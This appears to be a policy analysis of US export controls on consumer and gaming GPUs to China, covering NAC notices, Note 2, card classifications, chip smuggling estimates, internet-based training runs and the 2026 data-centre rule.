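An exporter who wants to send a faster gaming card to China can try License Exception NAC. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), the exporter files a notice in BIS's online licensing system and waits 25 days, after which BIS confirms that the exporter may use the exception and issues a number for the shipment. BIS can instead tell the exporter to apply for an ordinary licence. NAC requires a written purchase order, so a distributor can't use it to build up stock in China without a buyer.

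NAC applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It also applies to companies based in those places, or with a parent there, when they take delivery elsewhere. In April 2024 BIS moved two other country groups, D:1 and D:4, which include Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, to a separate exception, ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized), which requires no notice. An exporter can send an RTX 4090 to Riyadh with a purchase order, but has to ask BIS before sending one to Shanghai.

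NAC is closer to a short licence application than to an exemption. IAPS points out that BIS has discretion over its use and concludes that Chinese buyers probably have partial legal access to these cards. Outsiders can't easily measure the extent of that access, because the law requires BIS to withhold certain categories of licensing information unless releasing them is in the national interest. Nvidia seems not to have expected routine approval. It designed a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, which would have made little sense if it could reliably export the original after giving notice and waiting 25 days.

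The rule of 19 November 2026 appears to have left both Note 2 and NAC in place. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reported that this plan had revised NAC and ACA. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) names the licence exceptions removed along with the plan, and neither NAC nor ACA is among them. The only changes the article describes to the 3A090 entry concern chip factories.

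The same rule does limit the use of NAC. Its new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies generally allows no licence exceptions, so exporters can't use NAC to supply an RTX 5090 to such a data centre once it exceeds the rule's computing limit. But that control covers only chips listed in 3A090 and the equipment that contains them. Gaming cards below 4,800 aren't listed, so they apparently don't count towards the limit, however many the data centre installs.

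The rule also means exporters now need a licence to send listed chips, including the RTX 5090, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this applies regardless of use. Licence exception ACA, as BIS wrote it in 2024, doesn't cover these five countries. National Law Review reports that most licence exceptions are unavailable there, but that one for manufacturing and several it doesn't name are available. Unless one of those covers gaming cards, an exporter now needs a licence to supply RTX 5090s to a computer shop in São Paulo, but not to supply the next model down.

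### Classifying real cards

The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications and are not official classifications. The last column shows how the rules treat a sale to an ordinary customer in China.

| Card | Market | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | Games | 1,976 | 7.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Games | 2,565 | 8.7 | Outside 3A090 |
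| RTX 4090D | Games, China | 4,707 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | 8.7 | NAC or a licence |
| RTX 5090D | Games, China | 4,750 | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5090 | Games | 6,704 | 8.9 | NAC or a licence |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | Full licence |
| L40S | Data centres | 5,864 | 9.6 | Full licence |

Nvidia advertises the mid-range RTX 5070 at 988 trillion 4-bit operations per second with zeros skipped, so its TPP is half of 988 multiplied by 4, or 1,976. The chip measures 263 square millimetres, so its density is 7.5. Those scores would put it in 3A090.a, but Note 2 exempts it because Nvidia sells it for games and its TPP is below 4,800.

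Nvidia advertised the RTX 4090, its 2022 flagship, at 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Halving that figure and multiplying by 8 gives about 5,285. Although the card is a gaming product, the result is over 4,800, so the card stays in 3A090.a and selling it to China requires NAC or a licence.

Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for China by switching off 14 more of the chip's processing blocks, leaving 114 of the RTX 4090's 128. That lowers the TPP to 4,707, about 2 per cent below the threshold. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* (2024) confirms that Nvidia can sell this card in China but not the original. The article also mentions a performance density test, but that test doesn't apply to gaming cards. If it did, the 4090D's density of 7.7 would put it in the strictest tier.

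PC Gamer had first reported that the card, at 73.5 trillion operations per second, seemed to exceed the limit of 70 "weighted teraflops" in a newly published document. Nvidia then explained that the limit applies to whole systems, not individual cards. The two numbers also weren't comparable, because 73.5 is a 32-bit speed and weighted teraflops, the older measure, count only 64-bit arithmetic. A small exporter could confuse the two measures too, since a specialist magazine did.

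The L40S uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, with more of it switched on. Its TPP is only 11 per cent higher, but Nvidia sells it for servers, so it qualifies for neither Note 2 nor NAC. On 23 October 2023, days after that month's rule was issued, the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more applied immediately, instead of from 17 November. Nvidia's notice to investors named the L40S, A100, A800, H100 and H800, but not the RTX 4090. Since January 2026 the L40S has had an easier route to a licence, because its specifications are far below the ceilings for case-by-case review, but each sale still needs one.

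The L4, a small server card, shares a chip design with the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. Only the L4 needs a licence, even though the RTX 4070 Ti is about a third faster by TPP and has more memory bandwidth. The L4 does have twice the memory, at 24 gigabytes, and draws about a quarter of the power. Both differences matter to a data centre, but neither score measures them.

Workstation cards, which engineers and film studios put in desktop machines, are harder to classify. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in a Workstation Edition and a Server Edition. Both use the RTX 5090's chip design and have a TPP of around 8,000. The Server Edition needs a full licence, but the Workstation Edition could qualify for NAC if Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Customers can install workstation cards in racks as well as in desktop machines.

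Nvidia limited the RTX 5090D of January 2025 more selectively than its predecessor. It cut the card's advertised AI speed by 29 per cent from that of the RTX 5090, which gives a TPP of 4,750, but kept the same number of general processing cores, so Chinese gamers lost very little. In August 2025 a revised version, the 5090D V2, kept that AI speed but reduced memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and memory bandwidth from 1.79 to 1.34 terabytes per second.

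No published limit explains the second cut. The likely reason is the bandwidth limit that the US government set by private letter in April 2025, which was 1.4 terabytes per second according to press reports. If so, a card that Note 2 exempts can still lose its market because of a letter, as the H20 did.

The Chinese government has also acted against this family of products. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

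### What shows that a chip is for data centres

Note 2 doesn't list the features that make a chip a data-centre chip, so an exporter has to make its case with physical and commercial evidence. A server card like the L40S has no fan because it relies on the rack's airflow, while a gaming card has large fans and is often too thick to pack closely. An H100 in its SXM form doesn't fit in a desktop computer. The commercial evidence comes from the product page, the data sheet, the customers the sales team visits, and what the warranty covers.

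Nvidia's driver licence is good evidence for the claim that the company doesn't market its GeForce gaming cards for data centres. In late 2017, Nvidia added a clause prohibiting deployment in data centres to the licence for the cards' proprietary driver, the software that lets a computer use them. That was almost six years before Note 2, so Nvidia can't have written the clause to get round the note. IAPS lists the clause among the practical obstacles to using the cards in data centres, along with the loss of warranty and support.

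The clause is a weak barrier. It is a term in a private contract, so Nvidia would have to find the offender and enforce it, possibly in a Chinese court. Breaking it isn't in itself an export offence. Nvidia's explanation was that gaming cards aren't built for the constant load of a data centre, but this is hard to reconcile with the original clause's exception for blockchain processing, because cryptocurrency mining also runs cards day and night. The more plausible motive is to push companies towards server cards. This suggests that gaming cards do work in data centres, since Nvidia would otherwise have no need to forbid their use there.

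IAPS suggests that manufacturers go further by voiding the warranty of any consumer card they suspect was used in a data centre in a country of concern, publicly refusing those data centres support and software updates, and screening distributors more carefully. These measures would raise the cost of large clusters without affecting gamers. They would have less effect on a buyer with its own engineers, who may not need Nvidia's help.

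### The presumption for chip factories

Unlike Nvidia, a factory that manufactures another company's design often doesn't know what the chip was designed for. BIS has reversed the burden of proof for such factories. Among them, the law firm ArentFox Schiff distinguishes a "front-end fabricator" such as TSMC, which creates the circuits on the silicon wafer, from an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company, which packages and tests the finished chips.

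Morrison Foerster note that since January 2025 both have had to presume that an advanced logic chip (roughly one from the 16/14-nanometre generation or later) belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centres. Because of the second presumption, a customer can't qualify for the Note 2 exemption just by stating that the chip is for phones.

BIS (2025) gives several reasons to distrust such statements. The previous warning sign was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. Contracts can forbid a factory to examine the customer's design file, and the file doesn't always show how fast the chip will be. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and then pay a packaging company to build it into a product above it. BIS also reports persistent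 evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. In the best-known suspected case, press reports in 2024 said that a TSMC chip made for the Chinese designer Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

A factory can overcome the presumption in three ways. The simplest is to make the chip for a trusted designer. BIS lists "approved" designers, including Apple and Nvidia, and also recognises "authorized" designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries. Authorized designers must have no Chinese parent company and must agree to give the factory information to pass on to BIS. The second way is for the factory to package the chip itself and attest that the transistor count is below the limit described earlier. The third is for an approved packaging company to make that attestation.

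Authorized status was meant to be transitional. From 13 April 2026, a designer could have kept it only by applying for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. A few days before that date, BIS (2026) postponed this change.

The November 2026 rule closes the two routes based on transistor counts to designers if they or their ultimate parents are in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five newly controlled countries, according to National Law Review. A shell company in Singapore therefore cannot use these routes if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Such designers generally have to be approved or authorized. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the change as a way to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

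Factories also now need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip of this kind anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this will immediately disrupt Israeli designers, because Israel isn't among the places whose companies can be authorized. Israeli designers that already have approval are not affected.

The loss of the fast route through approved packaging companies has also caused concern in South Korea. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that it affects Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms, both of which had used the route to process orders from designers in third countries quickly.

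A factory can check a chip's transistor count, but the count is a poor guide to what the chip is for. The H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 billion transistors, while Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion. Even the RTX 5070 has 31 billion, slightly more than the basic limit of 30 billion. These consumer chips are allowed through because BIS trusts their designers. A new company with an equally harmless laptop chip must first earn that trust, which since November may take much longer if the company is based in a city such as Tel Aviv or Kuala Lumpur.

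### Intent or capability

BIS's reasons for exempting consumer chips are mainly economic. It describes its approach as calibrated and focused on key technologies, so that it doesn't undercut US technology leadership or unduly interfere with ordinary trade. Gaming cards are a mass-market product, and requiring a licence for each sale would burden thousands of buyers who have nothing to do with AI. But BIS evidently still saw some risk in gaming chips, because when it announced the 2023 rule, it said that the notice requirement for a small number of high-end models would make shipments more visible and help prevent misuse.

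The obvious objection to the exemption is that a chip's capability doesn't depend on its seller's intentions. An RTX 4090 multiplies matrices at the same rate in a home as in a military laboratory, and the law can restrict the weaker of two closely related products, as it does with the L4 and RTX 4070 Ti. The test also depends on decisions by the company that profits from the sale, since Nvidia chooses the name, cooler, driver terms and advertising. According to PC Gamer, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, threatened to control any chip redesigned around a cut-off to enable Chinese AI "the very next day". The 4090D stayed on sale even though it was redesigned around a cut-off.

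A technical test would avoid this dependence on the seller, but it is hard to find one that sorts existing products correctly. Memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed both fail, because the RTX 5090, a gaming card, is faster than the L4, a data-centre card, on both measures, with about six times the bandwidth. A test for fast links between chips would separate the RTX 5090 from the H100, but the L40S, another data-centre card, also lacks those links. Memory size works better, since gaming cards usually have less, but the RTX 5090 has more than the L4, and Chinese workshops already replace the memory chips on gaming cards to increase capacity. Designers could also adjust whichever property the test used, as Nvidia did with link speed in 2022.

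IAPS reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that it is very hard to stop chip designers from manipulating precise technical classifications and that nobody has proposed an adequate one. It therefore recommends that BIS keep the distinction between data-centre and other chips for now and eventually try to replace it with a technical classification. In the meantime, it says, BIS should monitor where consumer cards go and make NAC conditional on proper checks by the exporter. BIS should also refuse NAC to blacklisted companies and their close associates, and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

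This position is reasonable, partly because a company can't easily hide large-scale marketing to data centres. To sell them a hundred thousand chips, it has to pitch the chips to them, offer support and help server makers build machines around the product, all of which leaves evidence. The exemption also doesn't depend on intent alone, because BIS can assess the capability of any card with a total processing performance above 4,800 before allowing its export.

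But most of the IAPS safeguards work only above a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia needs no exception for the 4090D or the 5090D, so BIS cannot refuse one or attach conditions to it. BIS could still restrict these cards by private letter or by blacklisting particular buyers. Below 4,800, Note 2 also sets no limit on memory, bandwidth or the number of cards. A card with a TPP of 4,799 and 96 gigabytes of memory would be exempt, as long as its maker could plausibly present it as a gaming card.

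The fixed threshold will also become a problem as gaming cards get faster. The RTX 5080, the second-fastest card of its generation, has a TPP of about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach 4,800. BIS would then receive notices about a much larger share of the gaming market and would have to decide whether to examine each one or raise the threshold.

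## What exempt consumer hardware has been used for and could do

Note 2 doesn't limit how many exempt cards one buyer can own. How much that matters for AI depends on how many cards someone could collect and how well they would work together. The IAPS consumer GPU study, from about 2024, is the most detailed attempt to work this out.

### A simulated stockpile

IAPS simulated Chinese actors, whom it calls "the stockpiler", trying to buy as many high-end gaming cards as they could up to 2035. It also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing to estimate how much speed the cards would lose in large jobs.

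IAPS ran three scenarios. In the baseline, the stockpiler imports gaming cards legally but limits the quantity to avoid provoking tighter controls from the US and its allies. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same. In the "massive investment" scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS used this as an upper bound but found it implausible, because BIS would probably react to imports on that scale. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, the stockpiler has less legal access and must smuggle some of the cards.

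The simulated supercomputer reached hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to roughly a third. That would still leave a large stockpile by the standards of 2024, when developers typically trained the most advanced models on tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs.

Consumer cards are attractive mainly for their price. IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer about three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. Current list prices are roughly consistent with that estimate. The RTX 5070 costs $549 and has an eighth of an H100's TPP, so it costs about $4,400 per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100). A data-centre chip of the H100's generation, at a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000, costs about six times as much. Shops often charge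 more than the list price for the fastest gaming cards, which narrows the difference.

In practice, though, gaming cards are slower. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A gaming card at a tenth of the price would still do over three times as much training per dollar spent on chips at the 2025 ratio, and twice as much at the 2035 ratio. Other costs, such as electricity, reduce this advantage. Matching the 8-bit arithmetic speed of one H100 takes 2.4 to 4.7 RTX 5090s, depending on the mode, and at their rated power they would draw two to four times as much electricity.

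IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years it could train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. But it could not keep up with the frontier, and would probably provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips.

Whether anyone would try depended largely on those Chinese chips. IAPS expected them to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, so if China could make enough and write good software for them, it would have little reason to use gaming cards except in the short term. Smuggled data-centre chips and rented foreign computing power could also make a stockpile unnecessary.

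### What has happened since

IAPS judged that Chinese actors were probably already using American gaming cards for small and moderate AI jobs. It relied on news reports that Chinese workshops were adapting cards for servers and AI work, and that resellers were stockpiling them. Its summary gives no number of cards for either practice, so this evidence doesn't establish the size of the trade. Orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which China's internet regulator reportedly stopped, suggest that larger buyers were interested too. But the Chinese training run with the best public documentation of its hardware, DeepSeek's V3, used H800 data-centre chips.

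Smuggling supplied much more than IAPS's stockpiler would have needed. In a 2025 working paper, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, estimates that the smuggled total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

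The RTX 5090D, the fast gaming card that Nvidia could sell in China without a licence, has 30 per cent of an H100's TPP, so it would take 2.2 million of them to supply 660,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers therefore probably delivered as much computing power in about three years as IAPS's stockpiler would have had at the upper end of its ten-year range. All of the smuggled chips were diverted, and a stricter definition of a gaming card would have stopped none of them. BIS has since approved at least another 880,000 H100-equivalents for legal sale, although Beijing has kept most of them out.

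China's own chips are still scarce. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. IAPS thought a stockpile likely in a situation close to this one, but the public evidence shows only workshops and resellers, with no cluster of hundreds of thousands of gaming cards. One reason may be that the simulations treated the US government as the main limit on imports, while the Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products.

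Data-centre chips have pulled ahead of gaming cards as forecast, but apparently faster than predicted. A three-to-one ratio is fair for the H100 against the RTX 5090, but Nvidia's Rubin is already 21 to 42 times as fast as the RTX 5090 at 8-bit arithmetic, depending on the gaming card's mode. Rubin is much larger and more expensive, so the difference per dollar is smaller, but anyone building a cluster from gaming cards now needs far more of them to match one new data-centre chip.

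The clusters have grown too. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a figure of about 300,000 H100-equivalents for the largest data centres at the end of 2025, such as the one Anthropic uses at New Carlisle. A million RTX 5090Ds would match one of them in theoretical computing power. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a stockpile that took until 2029 to reach that level would be about four years behind.

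### How much computing power is in gaming cards

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers only dedicated AI accelerators. It converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running, according to another Epoch AI estimate. No matching figure exists for gaming cards, but Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate.

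Nvidia's data-centre division, which doesn't include gaming cards, has brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's methodology. The rest comes from gaming, chips for cars and other products. If gaming brings in 10 per cent, which is probably a little high, and data centres 80, Nvidia earns one dollar from gaming for every eight from data centres. If a dollar spent on gaming cards buys three to six times as much performance as a dollar spent on data-centre chips, as IAPS estimated, gaming cards add between 38 and 75 per cent to the theoretical performance of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

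Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei made some of the 20 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia made 12 million of them, gaming cards would add between 4.5 and 9 million, or 18 to 31 per cent of the combined total.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Some data-centre revenue comes from network equipment, and excluding it would raise the gaming share. Newer data-centre chips give more performance per dollar than the ones IAPS compared, which would lower the gaming share. The calculation also ignores AMD's gaming cards and Apple's computers. Still, it would take an odd assumption about prices to make gaming cards a negligible part of the world's AI-capable hardware.

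For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Gaming hardware, however, is spread among far more owners. Epoch AI's ownership data show that the five largest cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at that time, while 4.5 million H100-equivalents of gaming hardware would mean 36 million cards like the RTX 5070, most of them in people's homes. To use them for a large training run, someone would have to buy many cards and put them in one place, or persuade their owners to connect them over the internet.

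### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train a model on chips in different places. A large cloud company can link several of its own data centres, or a community can pool its machines over the internet. The export rules already cover the chips in linked data centres, but community runs could use exempt hardware.

The main obstacle is the speed of home connections. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent exchanging updates. Developers have made the problem manageable by exchanging updates less often and compressing them, but this makes training less efficient. In one set of experiments Epoch cites, splitting a run over eight groups of machines instead of one had the same effect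 as cutting its computing power by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 groups suggests a run would need about six times as many operations as a centralised one.

The table lists the largest of these runs and those for which Pluralis, a company that develops methods for training models over the internet, recruited owners of consumer cards. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives the dates and sizes of the company's runs. Epoch AI calculated the number of operations for INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis measured it for Pluralis-8B. The other totals use the standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

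| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Machines of pre-approved participants |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 2 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s at a time |
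| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Gaming, workstation and some data-centre cards |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 | Home, cloud and rented GPUs |

The largest project, Covenant-72B, was designed for data-centre chips rather than consumer hardware. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia data-centre chips after the H100. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, puts the number of participants at about 20. Anyone could join without approval, but the hardware they needed requires a full licence for export to China.

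The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent, though it did slightly better on several other tests. Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and Consilience 24.2, which is about what random guessing would score. Lidin and colleagues warn that such comparisons aren't fully controlled, because the models differ in their training data and methods. But the result makes it hard to argue that slow connections alone prevent the training of a model this large.

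Pluralis-8B is the better test of consumer hardware. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe its training run in *Agora*. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at once. They admitted only what they call consumer GPUs, plus the L40S, partly to show that the system did not depend on data-centre hardware. The training loss, which measures the model's errors in predicting text, stayed only slightly above that of a centralised reference run, which covered a little under half as many steps. Later in the run, a large group of machines left together, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

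Gaming cards supplied less of the computing power than this suggests. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own, which supplied about 56 per cent of the pooled computing power if they were all the same model. Over the whole run, 55 per cent of the contributors' machines had RTX 4090s or 5090s. The rest had workstation cards or L40S cards, which need a full licence for China, and most of these were faster than the gaming cards at the 16-bit arithmetic used in the run. In late May, about half of the connected contributor machines had gaming cards. Based on published speeds, these supplied about 30 per cent of the contributors' computing power and 13 per cent of the total.

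Many of these machines can't have been ordinary gaming PCs either. Avraham and colleagues required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which is typical of a server. Pluralis says its runs include cloud machines, small operators who rent out GPUs, and people at home. So the run is also evidence that gaming cards work in servers, despite the clause in Nvidia's driver licence.

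The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second with 63 per cent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. By those figures, the scale was small enough that about 26 H100s could have matched it. Renting them for the 40 days would have cost about $140,000 at the price Sastry and colleagues assumed, so the network was a poor way to obtain computing power, though the engineering was impressive.

The network was usually full and turned away 3.3 million requests to join, but these came from only 612 internet addresses because the software kept resending them. Node0 had attracted more GPUs the year before, over 1,700 by Pluralis' count, but trained on less than a tenth as much text.

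### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times fewer than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. If Grok 4 used 6 × 10^26 operations, Pluralis-8B used about 20,000 times fewer.

Epoch found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold per year. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. So far, the 2026 runs don't fit that trend. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch gave three months earlier, and Pluralis' later runs were much smaller, although its September run was only a test of a new design.

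Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit for some time, and that gathering enough machines is the harder problem. The best precedent it gives is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar in scale to those of GPT-4 and Llama 3. This assumes that a volunteer network could train at full speed. The GPUs in Pluralis-8B ran at about 24 per cent of their theoretical speed. At that rate, a network the size of Folding@home would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in the same period.

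Epoch's more ambitious comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network it values at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. The comparison helps estimate how much money a decentralised network can attract, but it is less useful for judging an exemption for gaming cards, because Bitcoin miners are paid by results and so buy specialised machines. People paid to train AI would have the same reason to buy data-centre chips. Covenant-72B, which rewarded its participants, may be an early example of this.

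Epoch expects that networks for training models over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. It also argues that if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres, the rules will reach fewer models, because smaller ones can be trained over the internet instead.

That limit has exceptions, since someone may still be in charge of a training run over the internet. Pluralis operated a service that checked every machine before admitting it, assigned it a part of the model to work on, and could exclude it later. A government could regulate such an operator. But Pluralis has published its code, and a group that wanted to avoid regulation could run the service from another country.

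### Running finished models

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and a model that fits in one machine's memory can run without a fast link to other machines. Shortening the weights of a 50-billion-weight model from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it to 25 gigabytes but makes it somewhat less accurate.

An RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes of memory, can hold a 4-bit model of about 55 billion weights, with some memory left for the text the model is processing. A 24-gigabyte card such as the RTX 4090D can hold one of about 40 billion. Ordinary laptops can hold less. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, a developer's account of building a small model, notes that a 16-gigabyte laptop can't hold a model with 24 to 28 billion weights in memory.

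Some computers avoid the memory limit of a graphics card by sharing one large memory between all their processors. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* points out that Apple's machines can hold models too big for any consumer GPU. A computer with 128 gigabytes of shared memory could hold a 4-bit model of about 200 billion weights.

Consumer hardware is usually fast enough for one person. An RTX 5090's memory bandwidth would let it generate up to 65 tokens per second with a 4-bit model of 55 billion weights, which is faster than most people read. Shared memory is generally slower than a gaming card's, but many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which needs only a small part of the weights for each token. The same developer is trying to run such models from a laptop's disk, keeping only the most-used parts in memory. The test model so far has only 2.7 billion weights, so it's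 unclear how well this would work for large ones.

A hardware rule that exempts gaming cards therefore cannot control who runs an open model of up to about 50 billion weights. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone with one card can use them, including students and criminals. A cloud company serving millions of users still needs data-centre chips, because it has to answer many people at once and pay for all the electricity it uses.

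Running models has also become part of training them, because reasoning models learn from their own attempts at problems. Pluralis says that generating these attempts often takes over 90 per cent of the training time. In its approach, Macs generate the attempts and a data-centre GPU adjusts the weights. The Macs need enough memory to hold the model, but they can work separately much of the time.

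Another company, Prime Intellect, trained INTELLECT-2 in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, over 800 machines generated attempts for an existing model with 32 billion weights, and this network used four times as much computing power as the machines that adjusted the weights. A country with few data-centre chips could in principle reserve them for adjusting the weights and use consumer machines for the rest. So far this approach seems to be more of an option than a preference, since Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

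### How far behind is safe

If the purpose of export controls is to keep China from matching the most advanced American models, gaming cards are a small problem. A million RTX 5090Ds would add about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share, China has about 2 million, so this would be a 15 per cent increase. The cards' relative importance would also fall quickly. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a stockpile equal to 10 per cent of the world's annual sales today would equal 1 per cent of annual sales after about two and a half years.

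The assessment changes if the concern is what a model can do, regardless of whether others have better ones. By the figures used in this section, a cluster of 100,000 RTX 5090Ds could perform the 2 × 10^25 operations of a GPT-4-scale run in about 50 days. This assumes that the cards reach 30 per cent of their theoretical speed and that their 16-bit speed falls short of the RTX 5090's by the same proportion as their TPP does. At around $2,000 each, they would cost about $200 million. A million of them could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months.

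When frontier runs grow fivefold each year, a developer with a fifth of the computing power is one year behind, and one with a twenty-fifth is two years behind. The GPT-4-scale run is a thirtieth the size of Grok 4's, which puts it about two years behind the mid-2025 frontier. The resulting model could be considerably better than GPT-4, because developers have since learned to get more from the same number of operations. Epoch AI also expects that training over the internet won't trail the frontier by very much as methods and chips improve.

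Which of these matters more depends on the danger. A two-year lead is a big advantage in a military or commercial race, but a model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. In that case, a delay helps only if governments use the time to prepare, for example by improving vaccines or repairing insecure software.

The risk of a large private cluster also deserves more attention than the risk of millions of home computers working together. The internet runs described here gathered at most a couple of thousand consumer GPUs, and Pluralis-8B was trained with the equivalent of 26 H100s. A rich company or a government agency could assemble far more computing power by buying the cards. It would have trouble hiding them, since 100,000 RTX 5090Ds would draw almost 60 megawatts before cooling, more than twice as much as the 20,000-chip H100 cluster that Sastry and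 colleagues consider detectable. But satellite images and power company records can only show that a large data centre exists. An investigator would need sales records or access to the building to learn that it's full of gaming cards, and exporters don't have to notify BIS when they sell cards below a TPP of 4,800.

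## Exemptions for small quantities of computing power

In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips rented time on them in other countries to train models, apparently without breaking any rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as operators there built data centres to supply computing power to China. The US interim final rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this business, but only above a certain amount of computing power.

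### The limit of 12 million TPP

The rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who sends listed AI chips, or computers that contain them, to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. BIS reviews applications case by case, so going over the limit doesn't automatically rule out a licence.

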